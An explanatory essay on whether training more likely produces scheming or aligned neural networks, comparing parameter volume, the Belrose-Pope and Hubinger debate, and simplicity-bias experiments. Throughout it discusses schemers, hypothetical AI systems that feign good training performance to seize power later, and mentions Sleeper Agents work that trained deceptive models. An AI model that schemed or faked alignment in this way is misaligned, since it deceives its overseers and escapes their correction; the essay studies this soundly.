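# Counting Scheming and Aligned Neural Networks by Parameter Volume

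## What does it mean to count networks by parameter volume?

*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) uses "schemer" for an AI system that performs well in training as a means to gain power later for goals of its own. An aligned model also performs well in training, but it does so because it pursues what its developers intended. Researchers can't tell the two apart from training scores alone, so some have tried to work out in advance which one training is more likely to produce. One approach compares how many possible models there are of each kind. Counting by parameter volume means imagining that a network's parameters, its internal numbers, are set at random, then comparing the probability that the result schemes with the probability that it is aligned. This replaces listing kinds of model and counting them.

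### The plain counting argument

Carlsmith's example is a model that developers reward for collecting gold coins during an episode, roughly the period over which training pushes the model to do well. An aligned model has to value gold coins in that episode. A schemer might value paperclips over all of time, or staples, or happiness, and each of these goals gives it the same reason to collect coins now, since a model that scores well may keep its goals through training and get a chance to act on them later. Because many more goals can motivate a schemer than an aligned model, there are in that sense more schemers among the models that score well, and, other things equal, one should expect training to produce a schemer. The argument depends on scheming being an effective strategy, which Carlsmith treats as a separate and open question. It also compares schemers with every other kind of high-scoring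 model, including some that are not aligned either, such as a model that wants reward for its own sake.

The counting argument depends on what "more" means. Carlsmith concedes in a footnote that the space of possible goals looks infinite, so it needs a measure (a rule that gives each region of the space a size) rather than a literal count. It is unclear which measure to use, since "paperclips over all time" could be one goal or a billion, one for each design of paperclip. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope object that treating outcomes as equally likely gives contradictory answers depending on how one divides them. Their 2024 exchange with the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger brought parameters into the dispute.

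Parameter volume at least has a ready-made measure, because training a network from scratch starts with drawing its parameters from a specific probability distribution.

### Parameters, functions and the map between them

A neural network is a long formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. It multiplies its input by some of them, adds others, applies a simple nonlinear activation function, and repeats this layer by layer to produce an output. Training starts with initialization, where software draws every parameter at random, usually from a Gaussian or uniform distribution. A loss function then measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, write it as a function of both the parameters and the data. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses a small batch of data to calculate which way each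 parameter should move to lower the loss, shifts them all slightly, and repeats this with the next batch.

People who use a network care about the function it computes, meaning the output it gives for each possible input, and rarely about its parameters. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) introduced the term "parameter-function map" for the map from each setting of the parameters to the function the network then computes. SGD changes the parameters, and the map determines how those changes affect the network's behavior.

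Many parameter settings produce the same function. Reordering the neurons in a hidden layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, doesn't change what the network computes. A layer of d neurons has d! such orderings (*Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries*, 2026), or about 8 × 10^47 for 40 neurons. In some networks, the parameters can also vary continuously without changing the function. For example, with the common ReLU activation, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, doubling a neuron's incoming parameters and halving its outgoing weights leaves every output the same. Tanh, an S-shaped activation, does not allow this rescaling, but Zhao and colleagues point out that the signs of a tanh neuron's incoming parameters and outgoing weights can be flipped together.

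These copies do little by themselves to make one function's volume larger than another's, because nearly every function has them. The large differences in volume arise when a function leaves some parameters unused, which can then vary without changing the function.

To turn this into a measure, fix a probability distribution μ over parameter settings θ, and write f_θ for the function that the network computes at θ. The prior over functions gives each function f the μ-probability of all the settings that compute it:

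P(f) = μ({θ : f_θ = f})

If μ is the initialization distribution, P(f) is the chance that a network computes f before any training. *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) calls the set of parameter settings that produce f its neutral space, a term from evolutionary biology, where many genotypes can produce one phenotype. P(f) is the probabilistic volume of this neutral space.

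The size of a region of parameter space is measured by its probability under the initialization distribution because its geometric volume can be infinite. Scherlis and Belrose (2025) ran into this problem in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* with a set of small images of handwritten digits in which several pixels were never used. The weights attached to those pixels could take any value without affecting the network's behavior on the images. A region's probability is always finite, since the whole parameter space has probability 1.

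Training data come in through the posterior over functions. For a training set S, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, keep only the functions that label every example in S correctly and rescale what remains:

P(f|S) = P(f) / P(S) if f fits S, and 0 otherwise

Here P(S) is the total prior probability of all the functions that fit S. The procedure is equivalent to drawing parameters at random, discarding every network that makes a mistake on S, and counting how often each function appears among the rest. Scherlis and Belrose describe a softer version that multiplies the prior density of each parameter setting by exp(−L), where L is its loss, so networks that fit poorly count for less but are not discarded.

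In the strict version, the data rule out some functions but don't change the relative probabilities of those that remain. If one remaining function was four times as probable as another before training, it is still four times as probable afterwards. High-scoring schemers and high-scoring aligned models both remain by assumption, so their relative posterior probability depends only on the prior.

However, "schemer" and "aligned model" each refer to a class of functions, and the probability of a class is the sum of P(f) over all the functions in it. Suppose a thousand different schemer functions each have a prior probability of 10^-12, while one aligned function has 10^-6. Although there are a thousand times as many schemers, together they take up only a thousandth of the aligned function's parameter volume. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues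 (2025) summed P(f) over classes of functions of equal complexity. In one of their networks, the number of functions grew exponentially with complexity while the probability of each function shrank at about the same rate, so the classes had nearly equal total probabilities.

### A network with nine settings

The smallest useful example is a network with two weights. It takes a number x and outputs w₁·w₂·x, and each weight is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1. The nine possible settings of the weights each have probability 1/9, and the table shows the function each one computes.

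| | w₂ = −1 | w₂ = 0 | w₂ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| w₁ = −1 | x | 0 | −x |
| w₁ = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| w₁ = 1 | −x | 0 | x |

The only functions that appear are 0, x and −x. Counting by function gives each a share of 1/3, while counting by parameter setting gives the zero function 5/9 and the other two 2/9 each. The functions x and −x each have two settings because flipping the signs of both weights leaves the function unchanged. The zero function has five because, if either weight is 0, the other can take any value.

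Now suppose training requires only that the network not output a negative number when x = 1. That rules out −x and leaves seven settings. The posterior is 5/7 for the zero function and 2/7 for x, the same five-to-two ratio as in the prior. Counting each function once would make the two equally likely, but repeated random draws from the seven settings would produce the zero function more often.

### What the volume depends on

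The zero function's 5/9 share depends on the network. With a single weight, so that the output is w·x, all three functions get 1/3 and the two ways of counting agree. With three weights multiplied together, 19 of the 27 settings give zero, or about 70%. Architecture matters in less artificial cases too. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) studies matrix factorization, a standard test case in the theory of neural networks. It proves that when the network is deep relative to its width, the settings that fit the training data and also do well on new data fill much more of the volume than those that fit the training data but do poorly on new data. This does not hold when the network is wide relative to its depth. *Neural Redshift* (2024) examines networks with random weights, before any gradient descent, and finds a bias in the functions they compute that depends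 partly on the activation function.

A function's volume also depends on the distribution μ. If each weight in the two-weight network is 0 with probability 10% and −1 or 1 with probability 45% each, the zero function drops to 19% and the other two rise to 40.5% each. This reverses the ranking, although the network computes the same three functions. How much the choice of μ matters in practice varies. When Mingard, Rees and colleagues widened the Gaussian from which they drew the weights of a ten-layer tanh network, its preference for simple functions became markedly weaker. With ReLU activations, the same change barely affected the prior.

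The least obvious thing that a function's parameter volume depends on is how finely we distinguish behavior. Real parameters are close to continuous, and with continuous weights the chance of computing any exact function is often zero, so we have to measure the chance of coming within some tolerance of it. Suppose both weights in the toy network are uniform between −1 and 1, and a network counts as computing c·x if w₁·w₂ is within 0.01 of c. The zero function then gets about 5.6% of the volume and the function 0.5·x gets about 0.7%, a ratio of roughly eight. With a tolerance of 0.001, both shares shrink, but the share for 0.5·x shrinks proportionally more, and the ratio rises to about eleven. The ratio between the two volumes therefore has no single correct value until we choose a tolerance.

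In large networks such effects become enormous, because a low-loss region twice as wide along each of N parameters has 2^N times the volume (*Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, 2025). For a network with 31 million parameters, that factor has more than nine million digits. Scherlis and Belrose estimated the chance of drawing a trained language model of about that size, Pythia 31M, from its own initialization distribution. They counted any network in the surrounding region whose predictions stayed within a small tolerance of the trained model's, and got about one in 10^(3.6 × 10^8), a denominator of 1 followed by 360 million zeros. This estimate covers only one neighborhood, and reordering the neurons gives further copies elsewhere. At these scales, a million times as many schemer goals would multiply the count by only 10^6, while a modest difference in how tightly two functions constrain their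 parameters can multiply it by a number with millions of digits.

One can also define behavior more coarsely by looking at fewer inputs. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues identify a function with the string of labels that a network gives to a fixed test set, so two networks that agree on the test set count as one function even if they differ elsewhere. This is reasonable for image classification, but it could make it impossible to compare schemers with aligned models. If the test set contains only situations in which a schemer would act as an aligned model does, the two count as the same function. The inputs would have to include some where a schemer acts differently, say because it has a real opportunity to take power. Even with every possible input included, volume over functions could not separate a schemer from an aligned model that behaved identically, because a schemer is defined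 by its motives.

### From volume to a prediction about training

Even after the architecture, distribution and resolution are fixed, a forecast about trained models still requires answers to three separate questions, which are easy to confuse.

Which class has more volume depends on the parameter-function map. Carlsmith's argument does not settle the question because it counts goals. A long list of possible schemer goals shows that the total volume for schemers is a sum of many terms, but not how large each term is. A schemer's parameters must also encode more than a goal, since they have to support the reasoning that leads from a distant goal to good behavior today.

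Whether SGD finds networks in proportion to their volume depends on how training works, so knowing every volume exactly would not settle the question. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues distinguish the posterior P(f|S) from the probability that an optimizer such as SGD, starting from random parameters, ends at f once it fits S. Their definitions don't require the two to be equal. Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* identifies the same gap in the strict counting argument, which assumes that SGD is equally likely to pick any individual model that scores well. SGD might instead favor a whole class of models. If a town has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, but Bob prefers Mexican food, the numbers are a poor guide to where Bob ate. Carlsmith therefore gives more weight to a "hazy" version of the argument, which says that there are lots of ways to end up with a schemer, so the possibility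 deserves substantial weight unless there is a good story about why training would avoid it.

Carlsmith also shows how selection could outweigh a lopsided count. If there were 2^100 schemer-like goals for every other goal, and one step of gradient descent could at least halve the number of candidates, an advantage for non-schemers equivalent to a hundred extra steps would be enough to cancel the imbalance. A very large training run may have more than a million steps. Training might favor non-schemers because schemers have to do additional reasoning, for example. But if the two score the same and SGD doesn't otherwise favor either, the imbalance remains.

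The volume hypothesis treats SGD as a fair sampler of low-loss parameter space, and says that trained networks generalize mainly because well-generalizing solutions fill most of that space. Scherlis and Belrose think its strongest form, in which training draws from the posterior, is probably false for real networks, though they endorse weaker forms. Experiments have given conflicting results. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) suggest that the amount of data explains much of the conflict, since the advantage of gradient learning over random sampling generally shrank in their tests as the training set grew.

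The count also depends on the starting distribution. The prior P(f) describes a network with freshly drawn parameters, but developers of language models first pretrain a network on a large amount of text and only then apply reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model according to rewards for its behavior. If scheming arises at that later stage, SGD starts from a network that already has a lot of structure, and the volume that matters may be the volume around that network. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* holds that pretraining substantially influences the behavior of current language models even after reinforcement learning. In the toy network, if later training starts at w₁ = w₂ = 1 and can lower at most one of the weights by 1, three settings are within reach. Two compute the zero function, one computes x, and none computes −x, which had 2/9 of the original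 volume.

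## Why did the dispute over scheming turn to parameter volume?

Belrose and Pope published *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* on 27 February 2024, and most of the argument about parameters took place in the comments under it. The essay centers on a parody of the counting argument. A network that only memorizes its training data can do anything on new inputs, so there are vastly more memorizing functions than generalizing ones. By the counting argument's logic, trained networks should therefore overfit, doing well on the training data and badly on everything else, but in practice they usually generalize.

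Their example is a network that learns four-digit addition from 992 problems. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of functions that get all 992 problems right has about 430 million digits. The share of those functions that also get more than half of the test problems right was too small for high-precision software to compute, yet networks trained on this task do generalize.

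Neural networks can represent functions that fit the training data but fail on new data. Belrose and Pope show this with an experiment by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who added a loss term that rewarded mistakes on held-out examples. The resulting networks were nearly perfect on the training data and no better than chance on new data, and they usually lay close in parameter space to the good networks that SGD normally finds. Since these bad networks exist, something else must explain why SGD doesn't find them in ordinary training.

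One candidate explanation is that they take up very little parameter volume. The published essay instead blames the principle of indifference, which tells us to treat outcomes as equally likely when we have no reason to favor any of them. Belrose and Pope consider a repair by the philosopher Michael Huemer, who would apply the principle only to the variables that explain the others. This could save the scheming argument only if goals explained an AI's behavior, and Belrose and Pope think talk of goals mostly summarizes behavior after the fact. Parameters meet Huemer's condition much better, since they determine everything the network computes. Their initialization distribution also leaves little need for a principle of indifference.

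A draft of the essay had been closer to this view. In March 2024 the AI researcher Alex Turner posted a memo, inspired by the draft, which argued instead that both counting arguments count the wrong things. He said a repaired argument would have to measure how much of parameter space leads to scheming and how much does not, including all the duplicates that come from the architecture's symmetries. Turner thought this much harder than counting functions, and suspected that anyone who could do it could probably also make fundamental contributions to the theory of generalization. He disputed only the idea that developers could get a schemer just by scaling up networks, pretraining them and adding a little reinforcement learning from human feedback. He did not address training that deliberately makes an AI autonomous, or claim to have shown that scheming is impossible.

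### Many programs for one line

Hubinger answered the parody with a puzzle, asking which step is wrong in the following argument. Suppose a dataset consists of finitely many points arranged in a line. There is only one way to implement a line, while a memorizer can output anything at points outside the dataset. So there are more ways to memorize than to learn the line, memorization gets more total probability, and the learner memorizes.

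Going by their essay, Belrose and Pope would reject the inference from "more ways" to "more probable". Hubinger accepts that inference but rejects the premise that there is only one way to implement a line. Many different programs draw the same line, and adding comments or useless code to the shortest one makes more. All of these programs have to be counted.

A commenter suggested imagining the model as a one-megabyte file, which is 8 million bits. If the table of memorized data takes up half the file, 4 million bits are left free, so there are 2^4,000,000 such files. If a program for the line needs only a kilobyte, 7,992,000 bits are left free, so there are 2^7,992,000 such files, vastly more than the memorizing ones. The memorizer's freedom on new inputs doesn't increase its count, because any bits that specify its behavior there are among the same 4 million.

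The formal version of this is Solomonoff induction, an idealized method of prediction that feeds a computer random bits as its program. Each bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so a particular program of k bits has probability 2^−k, and shorter programs get more weight. Parameter volume can be translated into bits in a similar way, since a region with volume 2^−k under the initialization distribution takes k bits to single out. A sympathetic participant in the thread read Hubinger's talk of "bits" roughly this way.

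Belrose thought the analogy irrelevant, since nobody can physically run Solomonoff induction and gradient descent works very differently. Hubinger replied that his belief in deceptive alignment did not rest on the analogy, and that he had used the formalism only to expose a mistake in the essay. The line example works well as a diagnosis of that mistake, but it does not establish whether a schemer or an aligned model has the shorter program.

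Hubinger also claimed more broadly that counting arguments over function space are not generally well-defined, and that they would be the wrong way to count even if they were. The first claim is too strong for the essay's own example, because with finitely many inputs and outputs the set of functions is finite and can be counted. Belrose asked whether the functions over the numbers from 1 to 10,000 were not a well-defined object. The second claim is much harder to dispute, and some of the critics already believed it. When one of them pointed out that the draft had attributed the error to counting functions, Hubinger said he would be much happier with that version. His remaining objection would be that the counting arguments he liked "are and always have been about parameterizations rather than functions".

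### Had anyone counted parameters?

A critic in the thread found this hard to believe, because Hubinger had spoken elsewhere as though there were only one "saint". The word comes from his talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022), which borrows an analogy from the researcher Ajeya Cotra. In the analogy, a child inherits a company and has to hire someone to run it. There are three kinds of candidate: saints, who want to help; sycophants, who want the child to be pleased; and schemers, who want control of the company for their own purposes. Later in the talk, when comparing how complex the different kinds of model are, Hubinger counts essentially one model that has its developers' values built in.

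There can't literally be only one saint in parameter space, because rescaling a single ReLU neuron already gives uncountably many parameter settings for the same function. Hubinger replied that the source was the transcript of a talk in which he was explaining an argument at a very high level. He also disputed "uncountably many", arguing that there are countably many saints if models are programs, and finitely many under the priors he usually preferred, which cap total computation. Real networks store their weights at finite precision, so they would also have finitely many saints, though far more than one.

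The talk offers evidence for both sides. During the questions, someone asked whether "model space" meant functional behavior or the literal parameter space. Hubinger said that the mapping was not quite one to one, because a network can implement the same function in several ways, but that "it's pretty close." He said that most of the time he meant either the weight space or the space of functions over all inputs, as opposed to functions on the training data alone. So he had clearly noticed the distinction in 2022. But his line example depends on the map being very uneven. If the map were close to one to one, counting parameters would give nearly the same answer as counting functions, and the overfitting objection would apply again.

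Another passage of *How likely is deceptive alignment?* fits Hubinger's later account better. He said that if one accepts the work of Mingard and colleagues, a Gaussian prior on the weights, together with the way it maps into function space, mostly explains what deep learning favors. This is essentially a parameter-volume view, though he didn't call it that. He presented it as one of two possible worlds. In the first, similar training runs converge on the same solution whatever happens early on, while in the second the outcome depends heavily on the path that training takes. He leaned slightly towards the first, where the volume count is most useful, but considered both real possibilities.

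Whatever Hubinger had meant in 2022, his critics wanted to see the count. Turner notes in his memo that Hubinger had agreed that researchers do not understand neural network parameter space well enough to make such arguments effectively, and asks how his arguments could then have been about it. Belrose knew of no mathematics behind the counting argument for scheming, only informal comparisons. Another reply granted that it was clear why someone might think function space contains more schemers than saints. But the claim that more parameters implement scheming is a substantive empirical one, and it could easily be false.

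Hubinger largely conceded the gap. He said that people had not written up much good formal analysis. He explained that most of his own published formal work dealt with sycophancy, a more tractable problem, and that he had become more optimistic about settling the question by experiment. He pointed to his *Sleeper Agents* project, which trained language models to behave deceptively and then tested whether safety training removed the behavior. The critics replied that researchers had trained the behavior in on purpose, so its persistence is weak evidence of how often training would produce a schemer unprompted. Testing whether safety training removes a behavior also doesn't measure the volume of schemers.

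### The most realistic prior one can reason about

Hubinger thought that, without a measurement, one should argue from the most realistic prior that one can still reason about at a high level. He mentioned a circuit prior, which favors functions that a small circuit can compute, and a speed prior, which favors computations that finish quickly. Belrose objected that the circuit prior was no better than Solomonoff induction as a guide to gradient descent. A network's size, layout and running time are normally fixed before training begins, so SGD never chooses between a small circuit and a large one. Hubinger replied that he could easily restrict the formalism to algorithms of a fixed size and usually did so, though he did not spell out the modified version in that exchange.

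The two sides came closest to agreeing when a critic proposed using the prior that very wide random networks induce, which theorists can calculate as a Gaussian process. Hubinger agreed that this was exactly the sort of counting argument he liked. He added that such priors are hard to reason about because their low-level properties are tricky to connect to high-level ones such as deception. The critic, who had never seen such an argument, told him to make it.

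I think the difficulty Hubinger named is the important part of this exchange.

Simple priors are easy to calculate with, but they describe learners unlike SGD. A prior that describes real networks doesn't directly assign probabilities to motives, so anyone using one would first have to specify which functions count as schemers.

### What the new measure changes

Counting parameter settings instead of functions avoids the overfitting objection. If simple functions fill far more of parameter space than tables of memorized data do, a volume count correctly predicts generalization, and the addition example is no longer a counterexample. The inference from "more" to "more probable" can then be sound for parameter settings even though it is unsound for functions.

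The drawback of using parameter volume is that the conclusion no longer follows from ignorance. Belrose suggested translating "lots of ways to do X" as "the measure of X-networks is high", which makes it an empirical claim that people can debate. A later commenter illustrated the problem for counting with a biased coin that lands heads 600 times in 1,000 flips. Almost every possible guess about its bias is wrong, yet one can be confident that the bias is close to 0.6. If we weigh hypotheses by their probability anyway, the commenter asked, what does counting them add? A defender answered that one multiplies the number of possibilities by their relative probability. That is correct, but it means the number of possibilities can't support the conclusion without those probabilities.

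Carlsmith disagreed that reasoning from ignorance should count for so little. Commenting on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, he returned to the example of Bob, whose town has far more Chinese restaurants than Mexican ones. Suppose we learn that Bob went golfing last week, although the town has a thousand movie theaters and only a hundred golf courses. Counting venues would have led us to guess wrongly that he went to the movies, but it is not clear that we should now change our minds much about where he ate. Similarly, someone who knew nothing about machine learning could reasonably have given overfitting a substantial probability, and the fact that it didn't happen need not make scheming improbable.

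A stronger reading of the overfitting evidence is that SGD's success at generalizing shows that it also disfavors schemers. Carlsmith found arguments of this kind interesting, but noted that they quickly become claims about what SGD in particular favors. Such claims need their own evidence, as Hubinger's does. In another comment on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Matthew Barnett agreed that the counting arguments were weak, but not that they were literally no evidence. He also thought it was too early to conclude, as the essay did, that the chance of scheming emerging spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less.

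### Restatements since 2025

The thread under *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* resumed after GPT-5's release in August 2025. One critic cited an experiment by Langosco and colleagues, in which a game-playing network learned to run to the right instead of collecting a coin, because the coin had always been at the right-hand edge. Moving the coin in just a couple of percent of the training episodes fixed this. Astronomically many strange rules would also have fitted the altered episodes, but the network learned the intended one, presumably because the strange rules were more complicated.

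A commenter replied that a capable schemer differs from the strange rules for the coin game. Those rules mostly fail once the training data cover the right situations, but a schemer gives the right answers whatever its final goal is, so more data of the same kind does not eliminate any of those goals. Scheming does differ from overfitting in this way, and parameter volume alone does not remove the difference. However, the reply assumes a model already capable of scheming, and the commenter granted that counting arguments provide negligible evidence for doom if scheming is ruled out for other reasons.

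*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) restates the criticism with Bertrand's paradox, which concerns the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in that circle. If you pick the chord's two endpoints at random, the probability is 1/3. If you pick a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it at right angles to the radius, the probability is 1/2. If you pick the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle, it is 1/4. "Random" has no definite meaning until someone specifies the sampling process, and the essay argues that the same is true of a random goal.

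In the comments, a defender of counting did specify a count over parameters. Take a transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, with a quadrillion layers, and consider every possible way to assign values to its weights at a fixed numerical precision. Some fraction of these settings would give a superintelligence, and the defender expected only a vanishingly small fraction of those to be friendly. The defender guessed this fraction rather than measuring it. The count also compares friendly systems with all others, many of which would not be schemers. Giving every stored value equal weight is also a strange choice of distribution, because about half of the values in the usual floating-point formats have a magnitude above 1, many of them astronomically large, whereas initialization normally draws numbers near zero.

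*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* accepted this as a more reasonable starting point than counting goals and, unlike Belrose and Pope, allowed that counting can provide some evidence. But it argued that without a specific selection process, the proportions in the sample space support no strong conclusion. Of all the possible DNA sequences that would produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse, perhaps only a tiny fraction would produce one with legs, yet evolution produces legs readily. The defender had already granted much of this argument, saying that almost all the work is in figuring out how the details of training change the starting distribution.

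## Do randomly initialized networks favor simple functions?

Researchers can study a small network's starting distribution without any training by repeatedly drawing the parameters at random and recording which function the network computes. Most common architectures turn out to favor simple functions, although studies define "simple" differently.

### Counting functions in a small network

Valle Pérez and colleagues used a network with seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU neurons, and one binary output. Seven bits allow 128 different inputs, so a function is a list of 128 output bits, one for each input. There are 2^128 such lists (about 3.4 × 10^38), and the network can express almost all of them.

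They drew the parameters from Gaussian and uniform distributions of several widths and counted how often each function appeared. They made 10 billion draws from one distribution and 10 million from each of the others. The frequencies spanned as many orders of magnitude as a sample of 10 billion can reveal. If all functions were equally likely, the chance of any function appearing twice in 10 billion draws would be less than one in 10^18. The choice of distribution made very little difference.

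Zipf's law, best known from word frequencies, fits the ranking well. Under this law, the second most common item is half as common as the first, the third is a third as common as the first, and so on. With 2^128 functions, the most common one would make up about 1.1% of all draws, and probabilities would range over about 39 orders of magnitude. Most of that range is extrapolation, because 10 billion draws cannot show a frequency below 10^-10.

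To compare frequency with complexity, they wrote each function as a string of 128 bits and calculated its Lempel-Ziv complexity, a score derived from file compression. The algorithm reads the string from left to right and cuts it into phrases, where each phrase is the shortest that has not appeared before. The string 010101… needs only three phrases at any length, while an irregular string of 128 bits needs around twenty. In a sample of 100 million draws, all the high-probability functions had low Lempel-Ziv complexity. The plot leaves out functions that appeared only once, since a single appearance gives a function a frequency of 10^-8 even if its true probability is far lower.

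The same pattern appeared when they measured complexity by the length of a logical formula for the function, or by how often flipping one input bit changes the output. They also found a similar correlation in a four-layer convolutional network, where a "function" was the set of labels the network gave 1,000 small photographs. That evidence is less direct, because they drew only 250 parameter settings and approximated each labeling's probability instead of counting.

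### The description-length bound

Valle Pérez and colleagues had expected this pattern because of a bound that Kamaludin Dingle and colleagues derived in 2018 for a broad class of input-output maps. Applied to a network, it is

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) − b)

Here K(f) is the description length of the function f, and a and b are constants that depend on the network but not on f. In the exact theory, K(f) is the Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that prints the function's outputs. If a is 1, each extra bit of description halves the highest probability a function can have.

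The bound follows from a coding argument. Anyone who knows the architecture and the sampling distribution could in principle work out the probability of every function and give the likely ones short code words, much as Morse code uses a single dot for the letter E. A function with probability 2^−k then needs a code word of about k bits, the same conversion used earlier for volume. This code word and a fixed-length description of the architecture and sampling distribution together fully describe the function, so its shortest description can't be longer than the two combined. A function with no short description therefore can't have a high probability.

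The bound is only an upper limit on a function's probability, so the network may almost never compute a function that has a very short description. The bound also doesn't show that any bias exists, since a distribution that gave all 2^128 functions the same probability would satisfy it. According to the theory, however, the functions that turn up in random draws usually have probabilities fairly close to the bound on a logarithmic scale.

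The bound also requires five conditions. The map from parameters to functions must have a short description, because a long one would make the bound too loose to be useful. Many parameter settings must give the same function, since otherwise the functions' probabilities could not differ much. The map must also be nonlinear and have many possible functions as outputs. Finally, it should not mainly produce pseudorandom outputs such as the digits of π, which a short program can print but in which a compression algorithm finds no pattern. Valle Pérez and colleagues argue that neural networks meet all five conditions, though they consider the last one the least well understood.

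The case for the first condition is that each new input lengthens the description of the network only slightly but doubles the length of a typical function's description. This is convincing for large input sizes, but with seven inputs a typical function takes only 128 bits to write out in full, and a program that evaluates a neural network is probably longer. Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019), in *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy*, point out that the rigorous result covers only true Kolmogorov complexity, and only when it is large enough. They add that theorists do not fully understand why the bound works so well in small systems.

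Experiments can't use true Kolmogorov complexity because no algorithm can compute it in general. Confirming that a program is the shortest one that outputs a given string would require knowing which shorter programs eventually stop, and no algorithm can decide that for every program. Every study therefore uses a computable substitute, such as the Lempel-Ziv score.

### Conditions on the weights

Mingard, Skalse and colleagues also proved that a bias exists in a very simple network, the perceptron, which multiplies each input bit by a weight, adds the results, and outputs 1 if the sum is positive. With n input bits, the number of possible inputs that give an output of 1 is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 2^n − 1, provided that each weight is as likely to be positive as negative whatever the other weights are.

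The case of two inputs shows why. When w₂ has the larger absolute value, there are four possibilities. If both weights are positive, the inputs 10, 01 and 11 all give 1. If only w₂ is positive, only 01 and 11 give 1. If only w₁ is positive, only 10 gives 1, and if both are negative, no input does. The four combinations of signs are equally likely, so the number of inputs that give 1 is 0, 1, 2 or 3 with probability 1/4 each. The general proof shows that different combinations of signs always give different counts.

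When every count of inputs mapped to 1 is equally likely, there is still a strong bias among individual functions, because some counts belong to many more functions than others. With five input bits, each of the 32 possible counts has probability 1/32. Only one function outputs 0 everywhere, so that function has probability 1/32. At least 370 functions that a perceptron can compute output 1 on exactly half of the possible inputs. Their combined probability is also 1/32, so each has a probability of at most about 1 in 12,000 on average. The bias therefore favors functions with unbalanced outputs, which the paper calls low-entropy functions.

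Even among functions with the same count, some are more likely than others. With five inputs, the function that copies the last input bit is about three times as likely as the average function with that count if the weights are drawn from a uniform distribution, and about ten times as likely if they are drawn from a Gaussian.

To explain this, Mingard, Skalse and colleagues looked at the inequalities that the weights must satisfy to produce each function. In the two-input perceptron, the all-zero function requires both weights to be negative, which is true in a quarter of the weight space. The function that gives 1 only for the input 10 requires w₁ to be positive and w₂ to be negative and larger in size, which is true in an eighth. Both functions require two inequalities, but one of the second function's inequalities compares the two weights. In larger perceptrons, more complex functions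 typically require more comparisons among three or more weights, and each additional requirement leaves a smaller share of the weight space. The zero function in the earlier two-weight network had more volume for much the same reason. It is still a conjecture, even for perceptrons, that complicated conditions generally mean lower probability.

They proved that adding a ReLU layer strengthens the average bias towards unbalanced outputs (mostly 0 or mostly 1) when the layers are infinitely wide, with some restrictions when neurons also have an added constant term. As they added layers in their simulations, the two constant functions, always 0 and always 1, eventually took up nearly all of the probability. A constant function only fits a training set whose labels are all the same, and such sets are rarely useful, so we can infer little about trained networks from this part of the bias.

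### What happens when the bias weakens

A correlation between simplicity and volume doesn't show that networks generalize because of their bias toward simple functions. To test that, Mingard, Rees and colleagues, in their 2025 paper on the inbuilt Occam's razor, weakened the bias while keeping the architecture the same. They drew the weights of the ten-layer tanh network described earlier from a wider Gaussian, which pushes the network into a "chaotic" regime where small differences between inputs tend to grow from layer to layer.

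Mingard, Rees and colleagues compared networks whose initial weights were drawn from Gaussians with standard deviations of 1 and 8, the second of which makes the network chaotic. They trained each network on 64 of the 128 possible inputs until it made no mistakes, tested it on the other 64, and repeated this from 1,000 random starting points. About 1.8 × 10^19 functions fit the training half perfectly. When the correct function was simple, the chaotic network did significantly worse on the test half and typically learned a function more complex than the correct one. The other network's most common solution tended to be simpler than the correct function. When the correct function was very complex, both networks did badly.

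The chaotic network still strongly favors simple functions. By their estimate, its simplest functions are about 10^25 times as probable as the average function. This bias is too weak to produce the balance described earlier, in which the probability of each function falls as 2^−K and cancels the 2^K growth in the number of functions. Suppose the probability fell as 2^−0.9K instead. From 20 bits to 120 bits, the number of functions would rise by a factor of 2^100 while the probability of each fell by a factor of only 2^90, so the 120-bit functions together would be about a thousand times as probable as the 20-bit ones. A count of schemers would be just as sensitive to the exponent.

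They saw the same trend on standard image datasets. Widening the Gaussian or adding layers made tanh networks generalize worse and made random draws more complex, though these systems were too large for the full calculation. Pakman and colleagues therefore regard the volume hypothesis as a consequence of simplicity bias rather than a rival to it. The prior over functions is a property of the network, while which solutions "generalize well" depends on the test data. For large language models such as GPT-4, however, Mingard, Rees and colleagues think much of the recent progress likely comes from biases the optimizer adds during training.

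### How architecture sets the preferred complexity

*Neural Redshift* tested a wider range of designs. Its main experiments evaluated networks with two numerical inputs and random weights on a regular grid of points, and the outputs formed a grayscale picture. Simple functions give smooth pictures, while complex ones look more like static. The paper scored each picture by the average frequency of the waves needed to build it, the order of the polynomials needed, and how well it compressed. The three scores agreed closely.

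Almost every random ReLU network computed a simple function, whatever its depth and however large its weights. With tanh, Gaussian or sine activations, the functions became much more complex as the networks got deeper or the weights larger. Part of the reason is that larger weights only scale up a ReLU neuron's output, while they make a tanh neuron's output switch more abruptly between its extremes. For ReLU networks on Boolean inputs, Valle Pérez and colleagues found that adding hidden layers beyond the second made the functions simpler.

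Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, brought complexity down to some of the lowest levels with every activation function. Layer normalization, which rescales a network's internal values to a standard size, removed the effect of large weights. Multiplying internal values together, as attention layers do, raised complexity. The number of neurons per layer had no effect.

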